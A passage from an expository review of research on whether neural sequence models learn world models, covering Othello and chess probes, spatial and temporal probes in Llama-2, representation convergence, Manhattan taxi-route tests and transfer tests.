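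Knowing this form made the network easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, without repeated adjustment, and averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which gave 0.02 errors.

They expected the network to work out the board in its earlier layers and the legal moves afterwards. But in the second half of the game, it often had all the legal moves right before the layer where the probe first read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that needs only part of the board. The probes also became less accurate towards the end. Edits to the board still changed the predictions here, though, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

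### Many local rules

A person following a game of Othello keeps a mental picture of the board and updates it after each move, using the same rule across the whole board. In 2024, researchers traced the computations inside Othello-GPT to see whether it does something similar. They found many separate rules, each of which applies to only a small part of the board.

One neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable heuristic because a disc on A4 often traps the discs next to it, but it doesn't depend on who owned those discs before the move. When the result is wrong, later layers usually correct it. The rule applies only to this place on the board, so the network needs other neurons to do the same job elsewhere.

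The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of them, the researchers found a neuron in the middle or later layers that detected the pattern almost without error. When they switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5 percent on average. Other neurons respond to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because some squares are rarely playable early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many independent rules of thumb, although they could not rule out that it also has a single compact procedure.

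A transformer may have few alternatives to local rules. To update the board by one move, it would need the previous board, but that board is complete only in the later layers, and the network computes the current board in the earlier ones. It also has eight layers, far too few to replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time. In the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the post that reports the analysis, one participant thought it plausible that the local rules are close to the best this architecture can do. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, gives a more systematic account of how the model computes which discs are flipped. Each rule it describes checks whether a certain number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction before a "yours" disc.

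The Othello results are therefore much stronger evidence of fidelity to state than of fidelity to mechanism. The network represents the board almost correctly and uses it, but seems to compute it through hundreds of approximations instead of the one rule that generated the games. If these approximations fail only in rare positions, the network's loss can still come close to the entropy floor. A probe for the contents of squares can't distinguish the approximations from the rule, because it measures only the resulting board. It also can't show whether the network allows the same sequences of moves after two games that reach the same board, which requires sequence tests, or whether it uses the board when it learns something new, which requires further training.

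### Chess, and who is playing

Human games had given poor results in Othello, and Karvonen suspected that there were too few of them. Billions of human chess games are available online. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million of these games. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time, and the 16-layer network 99.8 percent. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data.

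| | 8 layers | 16 layers | 16 layers, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares read correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Players' skill read correctly | 88.6% | 90.5% | 69.3% |

The larger network scored slightly higher on both measures. Both networks trained on the same games for the same number of passes, so this compares only two networks, and by size, not by loss. The probes for squares also left out facts that aren't visible on the board, such as whether castling is still legal.

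For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. Without the edit, about 41 percent of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it still moved the piece. With the edit, 92 percent were legal. However, deleting one pawn also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct.

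The skill probe had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The network's transcripts don't include ratings, but estimating them helps it predict the next move, because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position.

Estimating skill can make a network play worse than it is able to. Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, after which the larger network scored only 16.7 percent against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of such games as played by weak players. When Karvonen added a direction for high skill to the activations, the score rose to 43.2 percent. In games from the normal starting position, the same change raised it only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. After the random moves, the network was probably predicting the moves of a weak player, which reduces loss on human games but hides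 part of its ability.

### Maps and dates in large language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are and when events happened. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to the places' latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City, and fitted similar probes to the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines.

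A probe can predict coordinates well even if the model does not represent them. If the model records only which country each place is in, the probe can still predict the average latitude of its French training examples for every place in France, and do the same for other countries. The results will look quite accurate, but the geography will have come from the coordinates used to train the probe. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training, then tested the probe on that country's cities and landmarks. For the other datasets, they left out one state, borough, century, decade or year at a time.

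The probe's score for each place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted location is. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion | Error on left-out groups, 7 billion | Error on left-out groups, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
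| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.473 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.264 | 0.200 |

The first two columns show clear improvement with size on all six datasets. The last two give weaker evidence for an internal map. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error on a country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had not trained on that country. The probe generally placed the country in the right direction from its neighbours but not at the right coordinates. On this stricter test, the largest model was hardly better than the smallest for the world or the United States, but it was noticeably better for songs, films, books and headlines. The gain in R² on the two maps may therefore come largely from better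 sorting of places into countries and states.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested smaller models from the Pythia family, whose probes were much less accurate. They suspected this was because Pythia had trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. They compared models by size, not by loss. Larger models trained on the same text usually have lower loss, so the trend with size is what we would expect if lower loss brought a better map, but it doesn't show how much the map improves for a given reduction in loss.

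A different objection is that much simpler methods find the same map. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which other words tend to occur near it. An older study of city coordinates found that three early language models did no better than such embeddings, though it covered only a few hundred cities. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns published probing analyses with static embeddings in place of a language model's activations. It argues that because these embeddings pass the controls earlier researchers used to rule out explanations based on word associations, the controls do not rule out those explanations. Where language models do better, the paper separates coarse sorting, such as putting places in the right country, from the finer ordering within a country that a real map would also need.

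*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation of where the map comes from. People mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, and the same is true of dates. If the distance between two places largely determines how often their names occur together, a word embedding trained on those frequencies will arrange the names as a curved sheet that resembles a map. The paper proves this for word embeddings and finds similar shapes in larger models. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds signs of time and place in final-layer embeddings, but longitude appears to have a non-linear form.

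The map still reflects something the model has learned about the world, because text contains real geography. But static embeddings are far too simple to predict text well, so the parts of the map they also contain can't be evidence of what a low loss requires. Better evidence would come from details that word associations miss, or from changing a model's record of a city's location and seeing whether its answers about distances and journeys change to match. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that respond to place or time, and they report that basic interventions on these neurons affected the models' predictions.

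### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

If there were only one good way to represent the world, networks with low losses should all end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), they observed that networks trained on diverse data develop similar representations even when they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. One reason they suggested is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly equal predictions can have very different embeddings, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about the representations that training produces rather than all those that a low loss allows.

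Researchers need a measure of similarity to test the hypothesis, and the usual measures have a weakness. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Park uses, gives both networks the same list of items. For each network, it subtracts the average activations and then makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of items. It then compares the two tables, giving a score of 1 if they are proportional and less if they differ. Gröger and colleagues objected in 2026 that much of the apparent alignment between whole representations comes from the effect of scale on the measure.

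A calculation with random numbers shows how this can happen. If two unrelated networks each give *n* items *d* random activations, their CKA is about

d / (n + d).

With 1,000 items, the similarity score expected by chance is 0.34 for networks with 512 activations per item and 0.89 for networks with 8,192. When the activations far outnumber the items, the activation vectors for different items are nearly at right angles to each other, so two networks' tables of similarities between items look alike even if the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks can therefore appear to converge just because they are wider. A fair comparison has to subtract this chance similarity.

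For Othello, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on sequences of moves and found that they learned very similar features of the board. The models all had the same task, however, so the result can't show whether different tasks also lead to similar representations. Park's experiment was designed to test that. Its world is the locations of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. A small transformer never sees the coordinates. It reads only questions and answers such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where the numbers that identify the cities are random. There are seven kinds of question:

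- the distance between two cities
- the area of a triangle
- the angle between three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the perimeter of a shape
- whether a city lies inside a shape
- whether two lines cross

Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently. Training on angles produced a smooth surface, training on distances produced something like a tangle of threads, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates in most cases. Because a probe finds only the arrangement it was trained to find, it can miss large differences like these. A network trained only on the question about crossing lines failed to learn it, but a network could learn it together with any other task.

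Networks trained on two tasks were more alike, even if they had no task in common. With two or three tasks, average CKA reached about 0.85 in the later layers. Chance can't explain this, because random activations would give a CKA of only about 0.05 with the 256 activations Park used for each of about 4,500 cities. The networks were all the same size, and those trained on one task were also accurate, so the experiment supports the idea that task variety drives convergence, over and above good performance. But all the networks shared one design and all the data came from the same map, so the experiment tests only part of the hypothesis.

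Unlike the studies of Othello, chess and place names, this one tracked representations and loss together during training. On the angle task, the loss first stayed level while the network grouped nearby cities together, then dropped as the map took shape. After about the first 15 percent of training, the representations hardly changed, but the loss kept falling and the answers kept improving. Most of the later gains must have come from something other than a better arrangement of the cities, perhaps more accurate calculation with the existing arrangement. Loss and representations also changed separately in Liu and colleagues' study, where hidden facts became easier to read after the loss had stopped falling.

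### Adding cities to the map

Someone who learns where a new city is can estimate its distance from Paris and its direction from Rome without further lessons. To test whether a network trained on all seven tasks could do the same, Park trained it further on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis.

When the new questions were about angles, the network also improved on every other kind of question about Atlantis, but when they were about distances, it learned to answer only questions about distances. Park then tried all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting the network to do at least as well on each kind of question as it had with the better of the two tasks alone. It often did worse when the pair included distance. Training on distances therefore interfered with what the network would have learned from the other task.

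The probes suggest why. Park trained a probe on the locations of 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the invented cities of Atlantis. The probe placed them fairly well if the extra training had not included distances, but its errors were nearly ten times as large if it had. The network had apparently stored what it learned from distances somewhere other than on its existing map. A network trained on the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis was not the problem.

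The network trained only on distance was also the least similar to the other single-task networks. Park called distance a divergent task and found that similarity between single-task networks partly predicted how well new knowledge would spread. This is a correlation from small networks in an artificial setting, and its cause is unknown. Even so, it shows a limit to what probes and edits can establish, because a network may have a single clear map and use it for its predictions, while further training changes its answers without updating the map.

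### Training a network on the state itself

In most of these experiments, a network records the state only because doing so helps it predict the next token. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, some of the networks also had to predict the state directly. The networks solve a 2-by-2-by-2 Rubik's Cube, which has about 3.67 million configurations, none more than 11 moves from the solution. Each training example gives the colours of the cube's 24 visible squares, followed by a shortest sequence of moves that solves it. It doesn't show how the colours change with each move, so the network has to keep track of them.

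The researchers trained three kinds of eight-layer transformer. The first learned only to predict the next move. The second learned to predict the colours that resulted from random moves, and then to predict solutions. The third learned to predict the next move and the colours at the same time, with a loss equal to the sum of the two errors.

The probes' higher accuracy on the two kinds of network trained on colours is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers trained these networks to predict colours through 24 linear classifiers, one per square, and then probed them with linear classifiers of the same sort. They were therefore looking for information in a form they had trained the networks to provide.

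In a more informative experiment, they edited the activations, replacing the colours of the current cube with those of another cube that was equally far from its solution but needed a different next move. The networks trained on colours were more likely than those trained with the ordinary next-move objective to choose a good move for the substituted cube, so their choices depended more on the cube configuration recorded in their activations. Although all the networks had to choose moves, the ordinary objective had left that record with less influence than it could have had.

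Models that learned the cube's colours as well as the moves were also better at solving the puzzle than models that learned only the moves. The researchers counted a solution as successful if it took at most three moves more than necessary. Learning the colours first worked better than learning them alongside the moves. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning, which helped most on cubes that needed many moves.

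The study compared training objectives, not networks at different losses, so the record might still improve if the next-move loss came closer to its lowest possible value. The networks that learned the colours first also had extra training on random moves. So far the researchers have tried only one design on one puzzle.

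## Behavioural tests in worlds with known rules

Researchers who know a world's rules can also use a model's outputs alone to test how faithfully it tracks the world's state, because they can work out which continuations are valid after any history. These tests need no assumption about how the model represents the state.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests of this kind and applied them to taxi directions in Manhattan. Their map is a finite automaton built from 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride is a sequence of tokens for the starting point, the destination, the turns (such as "N" or "SW") and the end of the ride. The automaton's state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, because a ride may end only at its destination.

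Trained models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the tests need a threshold. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each token in the continuation a probability above 0.01, and rejects it otherwise.

The compression test uses two histories of equal length that lead to the same state. The model generates 30 continuations that it accepts after one history, and the pair passes only if the model also accepts all of them after the other. Compression precision is, in effect, the share of pairs that pass.

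The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. Suppose a street leads east from intersection X but not from intersection Y. A model that distinguishes them should accept "E" at X and reject it at Y. The researchers list the shortest sequences, up to five turns long, that are valid at X but not at Y. Distinction recall is the share of this list that the model accepts at X and rejects at Y. Distinction precision is the share of the sequences the model accepts only at X that are valid only there.

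Neither the compression test nor the distinction test is enough alone. The program that guesses columns at random in cumulative Connect-4 accepts every move after every history, so it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of zero.

### Three ways to drive through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. The first contained the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contained "noisy" shortest routes, which they found after adding random delays to the streets in 50 different ways. The third contained random walks, which start at any intersection and take a random street at each step. They trained two transformers on each set, one with 89.3 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and analysed the one that did better on held-out routes.

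The models gave valid directions for between 96 and 99 percent of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Parameters | 89.3 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top next token valid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
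| Probe accuracy for current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The three models score similarly on valid tokens and on the probe, though the valid-token scores are rounded and no model was perfect. The sequence tests separate the models clearly, and even the random-walk model fails half of the compression pairs. It would pass them all if the continuations were one turn long, so its errors appear only further along the route.

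In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on shortest routes and got nearly the same results, with a compression precision of 0.108 and a distinction recall of 0.210. They also trained models to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to match their own later activations. The best of these models reached a compression precision of only 0.143.

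### How much depends on the threshold

A model can have a compression precision of 0.50 without treating half of all states inconsistently, because a single failed turn in any sampled continuation makes the whole pair of histories fail. With 30 continuations averaging 50 turns, each pair has 1,500 turns that could fail. If each turn independently had a one in 2,000 chance of falling below the threshold after the other history, only 47 percent of pairs would pass.

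The threshold also has a large effect. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests at other values, using smaller samples.

| Threshold | Random walks: compression precision | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest routes: compression precision | Shortest routes: distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
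| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

At the lowest threshold, the random-walk model accepts so many invalid turns that it hardly distinguishes states. At 0.0001, though, it does fairly well on both tests. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no model recovered the map at any threshold, which is right if recovery means a perfect score. But how closely the random-walk model matches the true map depends heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. The poor result for the shortest-routes model is more secure, since no threshold gives it a good score on both tests.

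### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied, to show what the errors look like. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and gave them to a program that used real streets wherever it could. When a route contained an illegal turn, the program added a false street in the required direction, choosing the street that let the route continue for longest. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

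Even if the model's internal map were perfect, the map reconstructed from its routes would look strange if the model sometimes produced a wrong turn. As a control, the researchers randomly changed turns in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random. The control doesn't rule out clustered errors, which could occur if the model had a good map but sometimes misidentified the taxi's position.

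The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, while ensuring it could still reach the destination in time. When they replaced one turn in ten, the share of valid routes fell to 6 percent for the model trained on shortest routes and 4 percent for the one trained on noisy routes. The model trained on random walks still completed nearly every route, and it completed 51 percent when they replaced three turns in four.

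### A good map and a lost taxi

The random-walk model's errors do come in clusters. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate record of the intersections and the legal turns at each. In 200 trials, they edited this record to replace the taxi's current intersection with one next to the destination. The model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new intersection in 93 percent of trials, and never did so without the edit.

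The record becomes unreliable on unusual rides. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, so when the pattern for the current intersection is weak, another can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. This confusion is often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. It does the most harm when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1 percent of the states in training but 5.4 percent of those in the rides used to reconstruct the map.

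Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs they inspected, they could read the same, correct intersection from the model's activations after both histories, even though 94 of those pairs failed the test. When they kept the histories but moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167. These results suggest that the model represented the shared intersection correctly and made errors in tracking its position later in the route.

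To test this explanation, they strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every turn. This removed about a third of the compression failures, raising compression precision from 0.524 to 0.691, and increased the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Weak tracking of the taxi's position therefore causes some of the failures.

Beckmann and colleagues make a good case that the strange map is a poor picture of what this model had learned about the streets. But the model's behaviour lacks fidelity to state on rides that rarely occur in training, which matters to anyone who relies on its directions. This failure barely affects the average loss, which would rise by only 0.001 bits even if the model's excess loss in those rare situations were a full bit per token.

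### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00. This network seems to compute the board through many local rules, so local rules can be good enough for it to treat different histories consistently.

The network trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, it completed 5 percent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 percent for the other network. However, the boards in the compression test came from random games, which are unlike expert games, and the championship network had also trained on far fewer games.

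The third application tested chat models on a seating puzzle. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement, such as "Person A is in seat 1", rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. When the statements left only one arrangement, GPT-4 always found it. The researchers then gave the models two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 had a compression precision of 0.21 and a distinction recall of 0.56. The best scores among the eight models were 0.53 and 0.57.

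These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models' scores can't be inferred from theirs. The test is also demanding, because a model fails if its answers differ on any of five further statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would have a compression precision of only 0.37. But its distinction recall would be 0.81, and none of the eight models came close to that. The models had also had training beyond text prediction and reasoned in writing before they answered, so the results aren't direct evidence about the effect of loss.

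### Searching for illegal chess moves

In chess, a tester can look for failures without choosing a threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) calls a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A complete model would also be able to produce every legal game. A model that always chose the same legal opening and reply could be sound without being complete.

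Balogh and Jelasity test only soundness, citing Gold's 1967 result that no learner can be sure of finding exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, even when a finite automaton generates them. Examples show only what is allowed. If no game in a collection includes castling, castling may be illegal, or the players may just not have done it. But Balogh and Jelasity also cite a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can come to produce only valid sequences if it doesn't have to produce all of them. The limit on exact learning is also less severe when every legal move has a reasonable chance of appearing, since a move's long absence is then evidence that it is illegal.

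The models were transformers with 86 million parameters, trained on six sets of chess games. Three sets contained random legal games. The other three contained high-quality games from the Millionbase database, games played by the Stockfish engine, and human games from Lichess. Each model played Black in 1,000 games that began with ten moves from its training data. White was a program that chose legal moves meant to make the model break the rules. In the attack shown below, it chose the move after which the model gave the most total probability to illegal replies. A model failed if it made an illegal move or predicted the end of a game that wasn't over.

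| Training games | Perplexity | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random moves | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 5.95 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Random, 2 million | 5.71 | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 5.76 | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 3.13 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 2.38 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
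| Lichess, 16 million | 2.16 | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

None of the models was sound. Training on more games of the same kind helped, but even the largest set of random games gave almost no protection against the attack. The Lichess model looks much better, but this may be partly because it plays well. Its games against random moves lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it also steers games towards familiar positions by choosing strong moves.

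One test started games with random moves. The Lichess model's failure rate was 67 percent after 20 random moves, 79 percent after 40 and 86 percent after 60, compared with about 39 percent from ordinary openings under a closely related attack. The model's apparent ability to follow the rules therefore depended partly on positions that resembled its training games.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to give equal probability to the legal options at each step, instead of predicting the move a player chose. On Lichess games, this reduced illegal moves from 15 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Games against random moves lasted far longer, but 91 percent still ended in failure, often soon after move 150, the length of the longest training game. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack a record of the board that doesn't depend on the game's length. A simpler explanation is that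 this type of transformer learns a separate signal for each position in a sequence, and the signals for positions beyond the training limit stay untrained. Models based on the newer LLaMA design, which encodes position differently, could still make legal moves past that point.

Training a model to report both the board and the next move made almost no difference. Probes could read the board almost perfectly from some of these models, yet the models still chose illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little effect on the choice of move. But they probed the last layer, where the network may no longer need the board. Karvonen changed a chess network's moves by editing its record of the pieces. The last-layer results show that an accurate record of the board doesn't guarantee legal moves, but they can't show whether earlier layers use the board.

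### Were these models near the entropy floor?

Vafa and colleagues report no losses for their taxi models, so their results don't show how close the models came to the lowest possible loss. Researchers could calculate that minimum for random walks, because they know the probability of every route. In a random walk, what comes next depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far. The compression test compares two histories that match on all three, so a perfect predictor would give identical probabilities after both and pass at any threshold. The random-walk model's failures therefore show that its loss was above the minimum, though perhaps only slightly.

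A perfect predictor of shortest routes could still fail these tests. The starting point and destination determine the whole route, so the predictor would give the correct turn a probability of 1 and every other legal turn 0. It would have low distinction recall because it would reject most legal turns everywhere. Most of the test histories also follow paths that no shortest route would take, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model does after them. The low scores are consistent with a model very close to the lowest possible loss, and reducing its loss further need not make it learn the map.

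Losses on different sets of chess games are not comparable either. The Millionbase model has a perplexity of 3.13, far below the 5.76 of the model trained on 10 million random games, mainly because human moves are easier to predict than random ones. Yet the Millionbase model makes many more illegal moves.

Comparisons within one source are more useful. As the training set grew from 500,000 to 2 million random games, perplexity and illegal moves both fell. From 2 million to 10 million, illegal moves fell by more than four-fifths while perplexity rose slightly. That rise appears under every training objective, which suggests that the test games differed a little. Even so, legality improved greatly with almost no visible change in loss.

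The models trained to treat legal options equally are a stronger counterexample. On Lichess games, their perplexity was 5.92, compared with 2.16 for ordinary next-token training, because they weren't trained to predict which moves people prefer. Yet they made fewer illegal moves. Their training included information about legal moves that next-token training doesn't provide, so this result isn't evidence about what models can learn from prediction alone. But it shows that a model can have a much higher loss on the same games and be more faithful to the rules.

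### The role of data coverage

The model trained on random walks may have done better for several reasons, since the three taxi datasets differed in size as well as in kind. Model size can't explain its advantage over the noisy-route model, because both had 1.5 billion parameters. The amount of training can't explain it either, because the noisy-route model processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion in one pass for the random-walk model. The random walks did contain more distinct routes, and that variety is part of coverage.

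The random walks contain, on average, more than 200 turns for each of the roughly 21 million combinations of intersection and destination. The shortest routes contain about five per combination, and these turns are spread unevenly because passengers cluster in some places. The random walks also include every legal turn, so the proof that exact next-token prediction recovers the automaton applies to a model with zero excess loss on these walks.

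Beckmann and colleagues compared several combinations of data, architecture and training objective, and judged that data mattered most. They could reliably identify 99.6 percent of intersections from the random-walk model's activations, but 17.1 percent from those of the noisy-route model of the same size. Adding an objective that rewards predicting the next internal state raised compression precision only from 0.523 to 0.556 in smaller random-walk models.

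Training on random data didn't always work better in chess. Even after 60 random moves, the Lichess model failed less often under attack than the model trained on 10 million random games. However, the Lichess model had more training games and may have finished its games sooner, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random data. The type of test also matters. Distinction recall requires a model to accept legal continuations that a good player or driver would avoid, while a search for illegal moves penalises only the move the model chooses. Random data helps more with distinction recall because it includes bad but legal moves.

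Random data can still contain very few examples of important situations. The random walks rarely put a taxi far from its destination after many turns, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such rides to the training data. The model would then train on more of them, and its errors there would have more weight in the loss.

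## Transfer tests: from predicting orbits to the law of gravity

Someone who understands gravity can predict a planet's orbit and also solve other problems, such as working out the force on the planet. Researchers can test a network similarly by giving it a few examples of a new task and checking how it extends them to other cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind.

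### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are consistent with many rules, so how a learner extends them depends on its inductive bias. If a network has learned that only the state matters, it should extend the examples in a way that depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, although it examines a network's answers rather than its activations.

Their simplest world is a line of two to five positions. Each token moves a marker left, moves it right or leaves it in place, and the marker starts at position 1 and can't leave the line. If the line has at least three positions, the histories "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers first train a network to predict the next token in random sequences. They then give each position a random output of 0 or 1 and fine-tune (further train) the network on 100 histories,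 each labelled with the output for its final position. They do this for 100 sets of random outputs, starting from the original network each time.

Write m(x) for the fine-tuned network's output after history x. The test has two scores, both averaged over the 100 fine-tuned networks:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for histories that end in the same state;

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for histories that end in different states.

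As in the taxi tests, a network has to do well on both scores. Because the outputs are random, two different states share an output half the time, so even a perfect learner would score only 0.5 on the second formula. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Short lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on five kinds of network, using the line and Othello. They also fine-tuned untrained versions, which could learn only from the 100 examples. Each cell gives the untrained version's score, then the score of the network trained to predict next tokens.

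| Network | Line of five: respecting | Line of five: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 |

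The trained networks did well on the shortest lines and worse on longer ones. MIT's article about the research, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, reports that the ability "faded fast" as the examples became more complex. That description fits the transformer better than the LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time. The LSTM still scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the longest line.

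In Othello, training on next moves left the transformer's score for respecting state unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing states. Yet the trained networks' top choices were legal moves 99.2 to 99.9 percent of the time, according to the paper's table. The text gives about 90 percent in one place but "nearly 100%" in another, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. These figures don't show how close the networks' losses came to the entropy floor.

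Training did teach the transformer something useful about the Othello board, despite its low scores. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board, including which colour has more discs. On that question, the trained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent. The trained transformer also did better on the other two.

The random outputs may be one reason for the mismatch. A network that represents a board square by square will tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by only a disc or two. This is sensible for most questions about Othello, but it lowers the score for distinguishing states when similar boards have unrelated outputs.

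Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into a ratio, the first divided by one minus the second, and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three questions, but they omit the signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are about the same size but negative, so higher ratios went with worse transfer. An untrained RNN with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this negative relationship, but the correlations stay negative without it.

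### Boards with the same legal moves

If these networks don't extend examples according to the board, they may be using something simpler, such as which moves are legal next. Two Othello boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that networks trained on next moves treat such boards as alike, so they calculated the score for distinguishing states twice, once for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and once for pairs with different ones.

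The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on other pairs. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line, where the middle positions all allow the same three moves. The networks only tend to group positions by legal moves, since a network that ignored everything else would score about 0 on pairs that share them. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

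In another test, the researchers fine-tuned networks to report the whole board. The networks often reported a wrong board that still implied the right legal moves. This is compatible with the accurate board probes in earlier studies. If a probe reads each square correctly 99.6 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only 77 percent of the time.

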